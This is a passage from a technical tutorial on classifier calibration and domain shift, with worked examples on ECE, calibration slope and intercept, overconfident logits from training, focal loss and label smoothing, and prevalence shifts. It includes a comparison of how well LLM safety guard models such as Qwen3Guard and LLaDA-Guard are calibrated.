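A low ECE can also be worthless. The forecast that gives every item the overall share of positives has an ECE of zero, and Chidambaram and Ge show how a similar trick can slip into a real comparison. They took a popular image transformer and kept its predicted classes on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then replaced every confidence with one number, the model's average accuracy on 10,000 separate images. On the other 40,000 images, this "method" easily beat temperature scaling on ECE:

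| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 |
| One constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 |

A reader who saw only accuracy and ECE would choose the constant. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a proper score such as log loss as well. In *JUCAL* (2026), by contrast, a method that calibrates models before pooling them came second overall but was among the worst on ECE.

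### Calibration intercept and slope

ECE gives the size of the error but not its cause. Two numbers from a logistic regression do better, at least when the error is simple. Take the labelled target examples and regress the true label on the classifier's logit z:

ln(P(Y = 1 | z) / P(Y = 0 | z)) = a + bz.

The intercept a should be 0 and the slope b should be 1. Medical researchers have long used this calibration model to test risk models on new patients, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* describes it as the typical one for yes-or-no outcomes.

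In the running example, z = 3(s + 4), so the true log-odds are z/3 − 4. With enough data, the regression gives a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of −4. The last column of the table gives the intercept when the slope is fixed at 1.

| Logit on the target | ECE | Slope | Intercept | Intercept with slope held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3s | 0.103 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| s + 4 | 0.380 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
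| 3(s + 4) | 0.414 | 1/3 | −4 | −12 |

The slope measures the scale error. A slope of 1/3 means the logits are three times too large, and a slope above 1 would mean they are too small. The intercept reflects the offset and is negative where the probabilities are too high. The offset is often easier to picture as −a/b, the logit at which an item actually has a 50% chance of being positive. For 3(s + 4), this is 12, which corresponds to a stated probability of 99.9994%.

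The last column follows a common clinical convention. *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model* estimates the intercept with the slope held at 1 and fits the slope in a separate regression. This intercept is the shift in all the logits that would make the average probability match the share of positives. If the scale is also wrong, the two intercepts can differ widely, as −4 and −12 do here. Comparing published intercepts therefore requires knowing which method produced each one.

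*Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains that a slope below 1 means low predicted risks are too low and high ones are too high, provided the average predicted risk is about right. The condition is needed because, with a slope of 1/3 and an intercept of −4, nearly all the probabilities are too high, including most of the low ones. A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since s + 4 has a slope of 1 but an ECE of 0.380. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) examined 40 medical papers that reported the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

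### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the problem that is hardest to fix.

1. **Ranking.** Compare the AUROC on the target with the AUROC on the source. If it has clearly fallen, recalibration may still improve the probabilities, but it won't restore the lost ranking.
2. **Offset.** Check the intercept and the value of −a/b. If the share of positives differs between the domains, expect an offset for that reason alone.
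3. **Scale.** Check the slope, and look at the reliability diagram for bends that a straight line in the logits would miss.
4. **Subgroups.** Repeat the checks for each source, language or type of text that has enough labels.

The last check can overturn conclusions drawn from the others. In the earlier mixture of forum posts and chat messages, the logits were too high by 1 for one kind of text and too low by 1 for the other. The pooled regression has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 0.8, which looks like mild overconfidence. But the slope within each kind of text is exactly 1, and dividing all the logits by a constant would not correct either offset.

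Each of these numbers needs a confidence interval. For 3(s + 4) with 200 labelled texts, half of them harmful, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.24 to 0.42 for the slope and −5.2 to −2.8 for the intercept. That sample is enough to establish both errors but not to estimate the offset precisely. The intercept is less certain than the slope because it describes texts with a logit of 0, and most of the logits are far above that. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulations like this more reliable than rules of thumb for choosing a sample size. If many texts come from the same author or conversation, resampling by author or conversation gives more accurate intervals than treating each text as independent.

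### Which uses need what

Some uses of a classifier still work when its probabilities are far off. If moderators review the 500 highest-scoring texts each day, they see the same texts whether the logits are s or 3(s + 4), because the ranking is the same. This use needs only good ranking near the top of the list. Offsets that differ between groups still do harm, because they can fill the queue with one kind of text.

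A fixed threshold works on new data only if the operating point is stable, meaning that the classifier catches about the same share of harmful texts and wrongly flags about the same share of harmless ones as it did on the source data. An offset in the logits changes these shares at any threshold, and a scale error changes them at any threshold other than 0.5. At 0.9, for example, tripling the logits raises the share of harmless texts flagged from 1.8% to 8.6%. A new threshold would fix either problem but would not correct the probabilities.

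Abstention is more demanding. Suppose a system acts on its own whenever the classifier is at least 90% confident and passes all other texts to a person. With the calibrated logits, it handles 48% of the texts and gets 3.7% of those wrong. With 3s, it handles 82% and gets 10.4% of those wrong. With 3(s + 4), it handles 91% and gets 41% of those wrong, even though the classifier's confidence is at least 90% for each one.

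Choosing a fixed share of texts instead of a fixed confidence level solves only part of this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that may decline to answer. It measures the gap between their accuracy on accepted items and that of an ideal system, which would accept all its correct predictions before any wrong one. As with the routing gate, a correction that keeps the scores in the same order cannot narrow this gap, apart from the effect of ties. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling clearly improved ECE but left the gap about the same, while averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it. The gap also widened as images from a similar dataset were corrupted more heavily, so abstention picked out the easy cases less reliably on changed data.

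Their result concerns the order of texts by confidence, which an offset can change without changing the order by positive-class probability. If the system accepts the most confident 48% of texts, its error rate is 3.7% with s but 14.4% with s + 4, because the offset moves the probabilities of clearly harmless texts towards 0.5 and those of doubtful texts towards 1. Removing an offset can therefore improve abstention considerably, even though the AUROC stays the same.

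Decisions that minimize expected loss need accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking. In the ovarian surgery example, operating was worthwhile when the chance of malignancy was above 10%. If a classifier distorted the true logit s to 3(s + 4), a patient with a predicted 10% chance of malignancy would actually have a 0.9% chance.

Combining detectors also depends on calibration. If two detectors make independent errors within each class and the classes are balanced, the best combined score is the sum of their calibrated logits. Two detectors like the one in the running example reach an AUROC of 0.977 when combined this way. If one detector's logits are three times too large, it dominates the sum and the AUROC falls to 0.963, even though the scale error doesn't change that detector's own ranking. A constant offset in one detector's logits wouldn't affect the ranking by the sum, but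 it would distort a rule that takes the higher of the two scores.

### Rare events and low false-positive rates

A high AUROC is weak evidence that a detector works well for rare events. Suppose a platform receives a million texts a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. Flagging even 1% of the harmless texts would cause almost 10,000 false alarms a day, so only the far left of the ROC curve is useful in practice. False-positive rates below 1% span a hundredth of the plot's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

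The classifier in the running example has an AUROC of 0.921. At a false-positive rate of 1% it catches 37% of the harmful texts. At 0.1% it catches 14%, or about 140 a day, along with about 1,000 false alarms a day. Another detector might catch 84% of the harmful texts with no false alarms and score the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC would also be 0.921, but it would catch six times as many harmful texts at the 0.1% rate.

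For this reason, researchers who study privacy attacks recommend reporting the share of positives caught at fixed false-positive rates, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. Measuring such low rates requires many negative examples. A detector with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless texts could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day on this platform.

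### Two studies of safety classifiers

Guardrails, or guard models, are classifiers that screen what people send to a chatbot and what it answers. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, asked whether a second model can tell when a guardrail has made a mistake, in settings where privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the texts. They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attacks on chatbots and harmless prompts. Each time, they trained the second model on 12 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The best of their fine-tuned models was Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the held-out datasets, its results were:

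| Guardrail under review | AUROC | ECE | ECE if one always trusts the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.781 | 0.206 | 0.307 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.766 | 0.230 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.732 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

The lowest ECE of any combination Faulkner and colleagues tried was 0.206. Small-sample bias cannot explain a value that high, because with ten bins chance would add at most about 0.06 on the smallest dataset (400 prompts) and less than 0.02 on those with 6,000. AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.78 across their models. They call it high for all of them, but "weak" would be a fairer word for the worst and "useful" for the best.

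The ranking did help with abstention. By keeping only its highest-scoring decisions, the best model for each guardrail retained 24% to 36% of them with an error rate of at most 10%. But Faulkner and colleagues measured that error rate using the test data's labels, and someone without labels would not know where to set the cut-off. So they advise against reading the scores as estimates of a guardrail's accuracy in use.

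Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried to get better probabilities from the guard model itself. Most guard models read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit. They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 examples and compared it with 12 other guard models on seven datasets held out of its training.

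LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard 8B. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, its area under the precision–recall curve (a ranking measure that concentrates on the positives) was 0.90, against 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe texts caught, was 0.69, against 0.78 for LLaDA-Guard. An offset error would produce this combination of better ranking and worse decisions, though only an intercept fitted on that dataset could confirm it. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, and this may explain part of the difference.

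They also measured the share of all examples on which a model is wrong with more than 90% confidence. In the running example, this rate is 1.8% for s, 8.6% for 3s and 37% for 3(s + 4). In Lek and colleagues' plot of their results, LLaDA-Guard has a low rate and a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard is substantially worse on both. This measure is useful because an average gap like ECE can hide a small number of extremely confident mistakes. For example, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same average ECE, 0.127 and 0.126, but their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50.

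LLaDA-Guard was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with an ECE of 0.160 against 0.071. It is unclear how much of its better calibration elsewhere comes from the new way of scoring, since the competing models had different training data. Lek and colleagues tested the same weights with an ordinary safe-or-unsafe prediction, but they compared the two versions on ranking and F1, not on calibration.

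## Where overconfident logits come from

The running example assumed logits three times too large, but ordinary training can produce something close to that. Cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits after the classifier classifies every training example correctly, when the ranking of those examples can no longer improve.

### Why training enlarges the logits

For one example with logit z and label y, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^z) − yz. Its derivative with respect to z is

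e^z / (1 + e^z) − y = p − y.

Each training step adjusts the weights to raise the logits of positives and lower those of negatives, and each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its remaining error. When a positive has a predicted probability of 0.9, the derivative of its loss with respect to the logit is still −0.1. That derivative reaches zero only at p = 1, which would require an infinite logit.

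Take a classifier with a single weight w that gives a text with feature value x the logit wx. Suppose the training data are two positives, at x = 2 and x = 1, and a negative at x = −1. Any w above zero classifies and ranks all three correctly. The average loss is

[ln(1 + e^(−2w)) + 2 ln(1 + e^(−w))] / 3,

which is 0.251 at w = 1, 0.0045 at w = 5 and 0.00003 at w = 10. It falls with every increase in w, so there is no best value. The same is true of a transformer that has separated its training examples at a logit of zero. Multiplying the weights and the constant of its classification head by any number above 1 moves every training logit further from zero on the correct side, and the order stays exactly the same.

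The bias term in the classification head behaves differently from the scale of the logits as long as some examples remain hard. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the bias is the average of p − y, so training brings the average predicted probability close to the share of positives in the source data. Cross-entropy therefore tends to leave a scale error on the source data but little offset.

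The growth slows as w increases. In the example, the derivative with respect to w shrinks roughly as e^(−w), so plain gradient descent takes about 150 times as many steps to reach w = 10 as to reach w = 5. Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which can make the growth much faster. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stops the growth. With a penalty of 0.005w² added to the loss, the total is lowest at about w = 3.1.

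### Log loss can rise while accuracy improves

Now suppose that new texts from the same source all have x = 1 or x = −1, half are positive, and the sign of x is right for 90% of them. The correct logit at x = 1 is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

| w | Confidence on new texts | Training log loss | Log loss on new texts | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.251 | 0.413 | 90% |
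| 2.2 | 90% | 0.074 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0045 | 0.507 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00003 | 1.000 | 90% |

If a fraction q of new texts fall on the wrong side, the average log loss on new texts is ln(1 + e^(−w)) + qw. The second term grows in proportion to w, so a larger scale can outweigh a real improvement in the classifier. Suppose further training reduces q from 10% to 8% but raises w from 2.2 to 5. AUROC improves from 0.90 to 0.92, yet the log loss rises from 0.325 to 0.407.

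Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, log loss on the test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that large networks can overfit in their probabilities without overfitting in their classifications. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks with less weight decay. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. A network with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, was also worse calibrated than one without it, but transformers mostly use a different kind of normalisation. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

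In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained an image network for 350 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After pass 150, the average test loss rose, but the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The network had become more confident in its predictions for both groups. Similarly, in the small example at w = 10, each correctly classified text adds almost nothing to the loss, while each misclassified one adds 10.

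Their results also suggest how large the scale error gets. For each of 11 combinations of network and dataset trained with cross-entropy, they found the temperature (the number by which to divide the logits) that gave the lowest ECE on validation data. The temperatures ranged from 1.4 to 3.4, and nine were above 2. The highest was for a text classifier for posts from 20 online discussion groups, and its ECE before the correction was 17.9%. These were convolutional and recurrent networks tested on their own source domain, so the range is only a rough guide to transformers.

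Berta and colleagues describe the conflict in terms of calibration. A network that gets every training example right has to be extremely confident to be calibrated on the training data. If it makes more mistakes on new data, the same confidence is too high there, although its refinement loss may still be falling. To measure the effect, they trained two convolutional image networks ten times on each of three datasets. They picked the final epoch (pass through the data) either by validation log loss or by validation log loss after temperature scaling, and applied temperature scaling to the chosen network either way.

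| Network and dataset | Test log loss, epoch picked before scaling | Test log loss, epoch picked after scaling | Accuracy of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6%, 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2%, 73.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9%, 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4%, 78.5% |

The gain was 2% to 4% of the log loss, except on the third dataset, photographs of house numbers, where there was hardly any. So stopping at the lowest log loss sacrificed only a little refinement in these experiments. The paper's opening figure shows a much larger split between the two kinds of loss, but Berta and colleagues switched off weight decay in that run to make the effect stronger.

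They also trained neural networks and boosted decision trees on 196 tabular datasets. On average, log loss reached its best value first, then AUROC, then accuracy, which fits the idea that ranking can improve while the probabilities get worse. But in their mathematical analysis of logistic regression, the order depends on the features. Calibration is best early when many features are about equally informative, but refinement can be best first when a few good features are mixed with many useless ones. They suggest that choosing the epoch by refinement might help when fine-tuning large pre-trained models, though they didn't try it.

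### How a new domain makes it worse

Fine-tuning sets the scale of the logits according to how well the features separate the classes in the source data. If those features are weaker evidence in the target domain, the logits may stay just as large while the true log-odds shrink.

If the logits of harmful and harmless texts are normal with means m and −m and a common variance v, and the classes are balanced, the true log-odds of a text with logit z are 2mz/v. In the running example, m = 2 and v = 4 on the source, so the true log-odds equal z. If the classifier relies partly on insults that are nearly always hostile on the source forum but often friendly banter in the target chats, the means could move to ±1 while the variance stays at 4. The true log-odds would then be z/2, so the logits would be twice as large as they should be. The classifier would give a text with a logit of 2 an 88% probability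 of being harmful, but only 73% of such texts would be.

If training had already tripled the logits, the two errors multiply. The means are now ±3 and the variance is 36, so the true log-odds are z/6. The text that had a logit of 2 now has a logit of 6, and the classifier gives it a 99.8% probability of being harmful, but texts with that logit are still harmful only 73% of the time.

| Domain and logit | AUROC | Log loss | Refinement loss | Calibration loss |
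|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, s | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Source, 3s | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Target, s | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Target, 3s | 0.76 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The classifier that started out calibrated has a higher log loss on the target mostly because it loses refinement. When the classifier has tripled logits, calibration loss makes up more than half of its log loss on the target.

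Weaker features also lower the AUROC, here from 0.92 to 0.76, so they cannot by themselves explain a classifier that becomes overconfident on new data but ranks as well as before. That requires a scale error carried over from the source, or a target on which the spread of the logits grows in proportion to their means. If the means instead move to ±1 and the variance shrinks to 1, the AUROC is still 0.92 but the true log-odds are 2z, so the classifier is underconfident. The Polish safety classifier that Górski and colleagues describe became underconfident on its new benchmark.

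Overconfidence seems to be more common than underconfidence, at least for images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models, including vision transformers, on ImageNet photographs and on copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, each at five strengths. Most models were slightly overconfident on the clean photographs and became more so as the corruption got stronger. Vision transformers' calibration worsened more slowly than that of most other families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images, much as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

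One family of models appeared to become better calibrated as image quality fell. These models were underconfident on clean photographs, and the general drift towards overconfidence cancelled part of that error. A lower ECE on one target domain can therefore be a coincidence that would not hold on another.

### Does pre-training protect against this?

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that starting from a pre-trained network can significantly improve calibration. In a more controlled test, Minderer and colleagues found that more pre-training data made models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. They pre-trained one convolutional design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, then fine-tuned each version on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a small version of the design, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a larger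 one. The best-calibrated models in their broader comparison had all been pre-trained on very large image collections, which may look like support for the benefit Hendrycks and colleagues reported, but that comparison was less controlled.

Longer pre-training made calibration slightly worse. For the larger version, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture matters most. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, and the controlled test included no transformers, so pre-training could still matter more for transformers.

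Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, accept that pre-training can help calibration but find that the benefit shrinks when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks come from different domains. This gap between domains is separate from any gap between the fine-tuning data and the data the classifier is later used on. An encoder pre-trained on Wikipedia and fine-tuned on hospital notes has the first gap even if it is only used on notes from the same hospital.

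In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that pre-training did not prevent overconfidence in a text classifier. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from 15 discussion groups and trained a much simpler convolutional network on the same posts. On new posts from those groups, BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%), but its ECE was more than twice as high (9.5% against 4.0%). Kong and colleagues attribute this to combining a very large network with few labelled examples, which makes it easy to fit the training labels almost perfectly. That agrees with the mechanism above, but the two classifiers also differ in architecture and pre-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

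BERT was also very confident about posts from five groups absent from its training data. None of its 15 classes could be right for these posts, so high confidence was wrong. However, the test doesn't measure calibration on a target domain where the classes still apply.

In *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder with about 125 million parameters, on several English classification tasks and tested it on other datasets with related tasks. Many of the classifiers were poorly calibrated, especially on the other datasets. In one test, they trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then evaluated it on judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The label means different things in the two tasks, so some of the error may come from concept shift rather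 than oversized logits.

Llama Guard 4's high log loss in the earlier comparison is just as hard to interpret. It could come from a few very large logits favoring the wrong class, or from an offset combined with a large scale.

### Training losses that limit the logits

Label smoothing replaces the hard labels 1 and 0 with softer ones. In the version that Mukhoti and colleagues use, the true class gets a target of 1 − α and the other K − 1 classes share α equally:

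target for class k = (1 − α)yₖ + α(1 − yₖ)/(K − 1),

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the derivative for a positive example becomes p − (1 − α). It reaches zero at a finite logit of ln((1 − α)/α), which is 2.94 for α = 0.05. Beyond that point, training pushes the logit back down.

Label smoothing lowers confidence even when high confidence is justified. If 99% of the texts with certain features are harmful, the best probability under this loss is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99, or 94.1%. Minderer and colleagues tested the effect by training image models with different amounts of smoothing. Without rescaling, smoothed models had the lowest ECE, but the best amount of smoothing depended on how badly corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling on clean images, the model trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength of corruption. They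 conclude that label smoothing mainly lowers confidence by a fixed amount, which temperature scaling can do more precisely. The family of models that seemed to improve on corrupted images was the only one they studied that had used label smoothing.

Entropy regularisation, which Kong and colleagues credit to Pereyra and colleagues (2017), keeps the hard labels but subtracts a reward for uncertainty:

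loss = −ln(probability of the true class) − βH(p), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy H is highest at p = 0.5. Since its derivative with respect to the logit is −zp(1 − p), the derivative of the whole loss for a positive example is

(1 − p)(βzp − 1).

Training therefore stops raising the logit once zp = 1/β, which for β = 0.2 happens at a logit of about 5. Kong and colleagues object that the penalty can also reduce justified confidence.

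Focal loss, which Mukhoti and colleagues recommend, gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p,

and setting γ = 0 gives back cross-entropy. They show that this multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

For γ = 3, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by about 1.29 when p is 0.1 and by 0.004 when p is 0.9. This slows the growth of a separated example's logit but, unlike the other two methods, sets no upper limit on it, because the loss keeps falling all the way to p = 1. Near p = 1 the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−(γ+1)z), so after the same large number of gradient steps the logit is about 1/(γ + 1) as large as under cross-entropy. In their experiments, the final-layer weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy,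 then became smaller as the cross-entropy network started to become overconfident.

Focal loss can also produce underconfidence, and for γ = 1 the proof is short. Suppose texts with certain features are positive with probability q, where q is above 0.5, and the classifier gives them all probability p. Their expected loss is −q(1 − p) ln p − (1 − q)p ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the logit is

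(1 − q)p g(1 − p) − q(1 − p) g(p), with g(p) = 1 − p − p ln p.

The difference g(1 − p) − g(p) equals 2p − 1 + p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is zero at p = 0.5, rises until p is about 0.98, and then falls to 1 at p = 1, so it is positive for every p between 0.5 and 1. If p is at least q, then (1 − q)p is at least q(1 − p), and the whole derivative is positive. Lowering the logit therefore reduces the loss whenever p is at least q, so the best p lies below the true probability q. For p at or below 0.5, the same reasoning gives a negative derivative, so the best p stays above 0.5 and the predicted class doesn't change.

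The next table compares the three methods. The last column gives the best probability for a group of texts of which 90% are positive.

| Loss | Limit on the logit of a separated positive | Best probability when the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 90% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 2.94 | 86% |
| Entropy regularisation, β = 0.2 | about 5 | 86% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | none, but slower growth | 77% |
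| Focal loss, γ = 3 | none, but much slower growth | 65% |

Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that focal loss does not in general lead to the true probabilities, but add that it does when each example has one definite label, as in most classification data. This defence assumes that the network can fit every label individually, as it does when it overfits. When the network has to treat similar texts with different labels alike, focal loss does not lead to the true probabilities. In practice, overfitting and the distortion from focal loss work against each other, and the result depends on how strongly the network overfits.

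On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they roughly balanced, and the best temperature for networks trained with focal loss was between 0.9 and 1.2. On a two-class task with sentences from film reviews, the pull towards underconfidence was stronger. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a recurrent network on it and obtained these results:

| Training loss | ECE | Best temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
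| Cross-entropy | 7.4% | 1.8 | 2.6% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 4.8% | 1.2 | 4.1% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 16.1% | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Focal loss, γ varying by example | 9.2% | 0.7 | 1.8% |

A best temperature of 0.5 means the logits were half as large as they should have been. Without temperature scaling, focal loss with γ = 3 gave more than twice the calibration error of cross-entropy, because on this task it replaced moderate overconfidence with severe underconfidence.

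## Why the right threshold moves on new data

Fine-tuning usually leaves little offset on the source data, so a large offset on a target domain points to a change in the data. The offset can come from a different share of positives, a feature common to all the target inputs, or annotators who apply a different standard. These causes harm the ranking to different degrees.

### A different share of positives

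By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is harmful are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the overall share of harmful texts. Under label shift the first factor is the same in both domains. Taking logarithms and subtracting the source equation from the target equation gives

correct target logit = correct source logit + ln(πₜ / (1 − πₜ)) − ln(πₛ / (1 − πₛ)).

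The added term doesn't contain x, so label shift adds the same offset to every text's log-odds. This offset equals the difference between the two prior log-odds.

In the running example, half of the source texts are harmful, so the source log-odds are 0. If 5% of the target texts are harmful, the target log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, and the correct logit is s − 2.94. A text that the classifier rates at 50% now has a 5% chance of being harmful, and a text needs a rating of 95% to have a 50% chance.

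| Logit used | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Harmful texts caught | Flagged texts that are harmful | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.921 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 21.8% | 0.356 |
| s − 2.94 | 0.921 | 96.0% | 31.8% | 71.4% | 0.118 |
| Always 5% | 0.500 | 95.0% | 0% | – | 0.199 |

Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, as it did for the tweets after the scandal. Accuracy also stays at 84.1%, because the classifier labels 84.1% of each class correctly. But nearly four in five flagged texts are now harmless, and the log loss is worse than if every text were given a 5% probability of being harmful. Correcting the logits fixes the probabilities, but the threshold is a separate decision. Keeping it at 0.5 after the correction would miss two thirds of the harmful texts, and accuracy would be only one percentage point higher than if nothing were flagged.

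If the logits are also three times too large, the offset looks bigger. With z = 3s, the correct log-odds are z/3 − 2.94, which is zero at z = 8.83, a predicted probability of 99.985%. Subtracting 2.94 from z without first dividing by 3 would move the boundary only to s = 0.98, a third of the way to the correct value of 2.94. A moderate offset can therefore produce an extreme best probability threshold when the classifier is overconfident.

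A change in prevalence can also make one model look better than another. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* compared ordinary logistic regression with a version that pulled its coefficients towards values suggested by a language model. On diabetes data, both models were trained on patients aged 29 or younger, of whom 21.2% were positive, and tested on older patients, of whom 49.5% were positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the modified version had an F1 score of 0.647 and the ordinary one 0.558, a gain of 0.089 (95% interval 0.039 to 0.143).

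The study then tested each model with a threshold of 0.25, chosen by cross-validation on the younger patients. The ordinary model's F1 rose to 0.724, and the new version's advantage was no longer significant. The same happened in all eight comparisons across two datasets. The new version had done better at 0.5 because it gave more patients a probability above the threshold, which helps when positives have become more common. AUROC was 0.773 for the ordinary model and 0.780 for the new version.

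Bayes' rule gives an offset of +1.29 for this change in prevalence, so for a model calibrated on the source data, the threshold that minimises errors on the older patients is about 0.22. The threshold of 0.25 chosen on the source data is close to that by luck. If the older patients had been healthier, it would have been too low to minimise errors. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of positives and the number of flagged items, so flagging one more item with probability p raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for F1 is therefore never above 0.5 on calibrated scores, and it is low when F1 is low, which tends to happen when positives are rare.

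### A feature that all the target texts share

Under covariate shift the correct probability for each text stays the same, and the classifier's own errors cause the offset. Write its logit as

z(x) = t(x) + e(x),

where t(x) is the true log-odds and e(x) is the error. On the source data these errors can cancel among texts with the same score, as they did for the short and long tweets. If every target text has a feature that was less common on the source, the errors may all contain the same added amount.

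In a transformer, this happens through the classification head, which computes the logit as w·h + b from the summary vector h. Fine-tuning gives weight to features that predict the label in the source data. If most harmful source texts were short comments and most harmless ones were long articles, the head learns to give short texts a higher logit for harm. If shortness changes h by about the same amount d in every text, each logit in a target domain of short comments is about w·d higher than that of an otherwise similar long text. This offset is only approximately constant because the layers below the head are nonlinear, so d varies somewhat from text to text. Topic or writing style can have the same effect.

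How much the ranking suffers depends on whether the two classes move together. If the target raises the average logit of harmful texts by a and that of harmless texts by b, with the spreads unchanged, then in the running example

offset = (a + b)/2 and AUROC = Φ((4 + a − b)/√8).

When a = b = 4, this is the earlier case, s + 4, and the AUROC is 0.921. When a = 1 and b = 3, the offset is 2 and the AUROC falls to 0.760. If the added amount instead varies at random between texts, with a standard deviation of 2 in both classes, the AUROC is Φ(4/√16), or 0.841.

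A feature that is constant across the new data can also weaken ranking, because it no longer helps to tell texts apart. Length may have separated many harmful comments from harmless articles in the source data, but it can't separate comments that are all equally short. A classifier that relied heavily on length would rank the new texts less accurately, and its scores would also shift by an offset.

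Plotting the scores of each class separately helps to distinguish this cause from label shift, which leaves both score distributions unchanged. For example, the Polish classifier's probabilities for truly harmful texts fell sharply on its new benchmark, and a lower share of harmful texts could not have caused this. Either the texts differed in a way that lowered their logits, or the benchmark's harmful label covered different texts.

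### Annotators who draw the line elsewhere

Imagine that each text has a severity v, and that the source annotators call it harmful with log-odds k(v − c). The number c is the severity at which they are evenly split, and k measures how sharply they distinguish texts around that point. If the target's annotators tolerate more, their dividing point c′ is higher, and the log-odds of every text change by

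−k(c′ − c).

This is again a constant offset. A classifier that learned the source annotators' log-odds would give probabilities that are too high for laxer annotators and too low for stricter ones.

Suppose the change is −2.94, as in the label-shift example, while the texts stay the same as on the source. The share of harmful texts then falls from 50% to about 20%, and the classifier's accuracy at 0.5 falls from 84.1% to about 68%. Moving the threshold to s = 2.94 raises accuracy to about 88%. AUROC is almost unchanged at 0.923. The small difference arises because the borderline texts have changed class, which changes the pairs of harmful and harmless texts.

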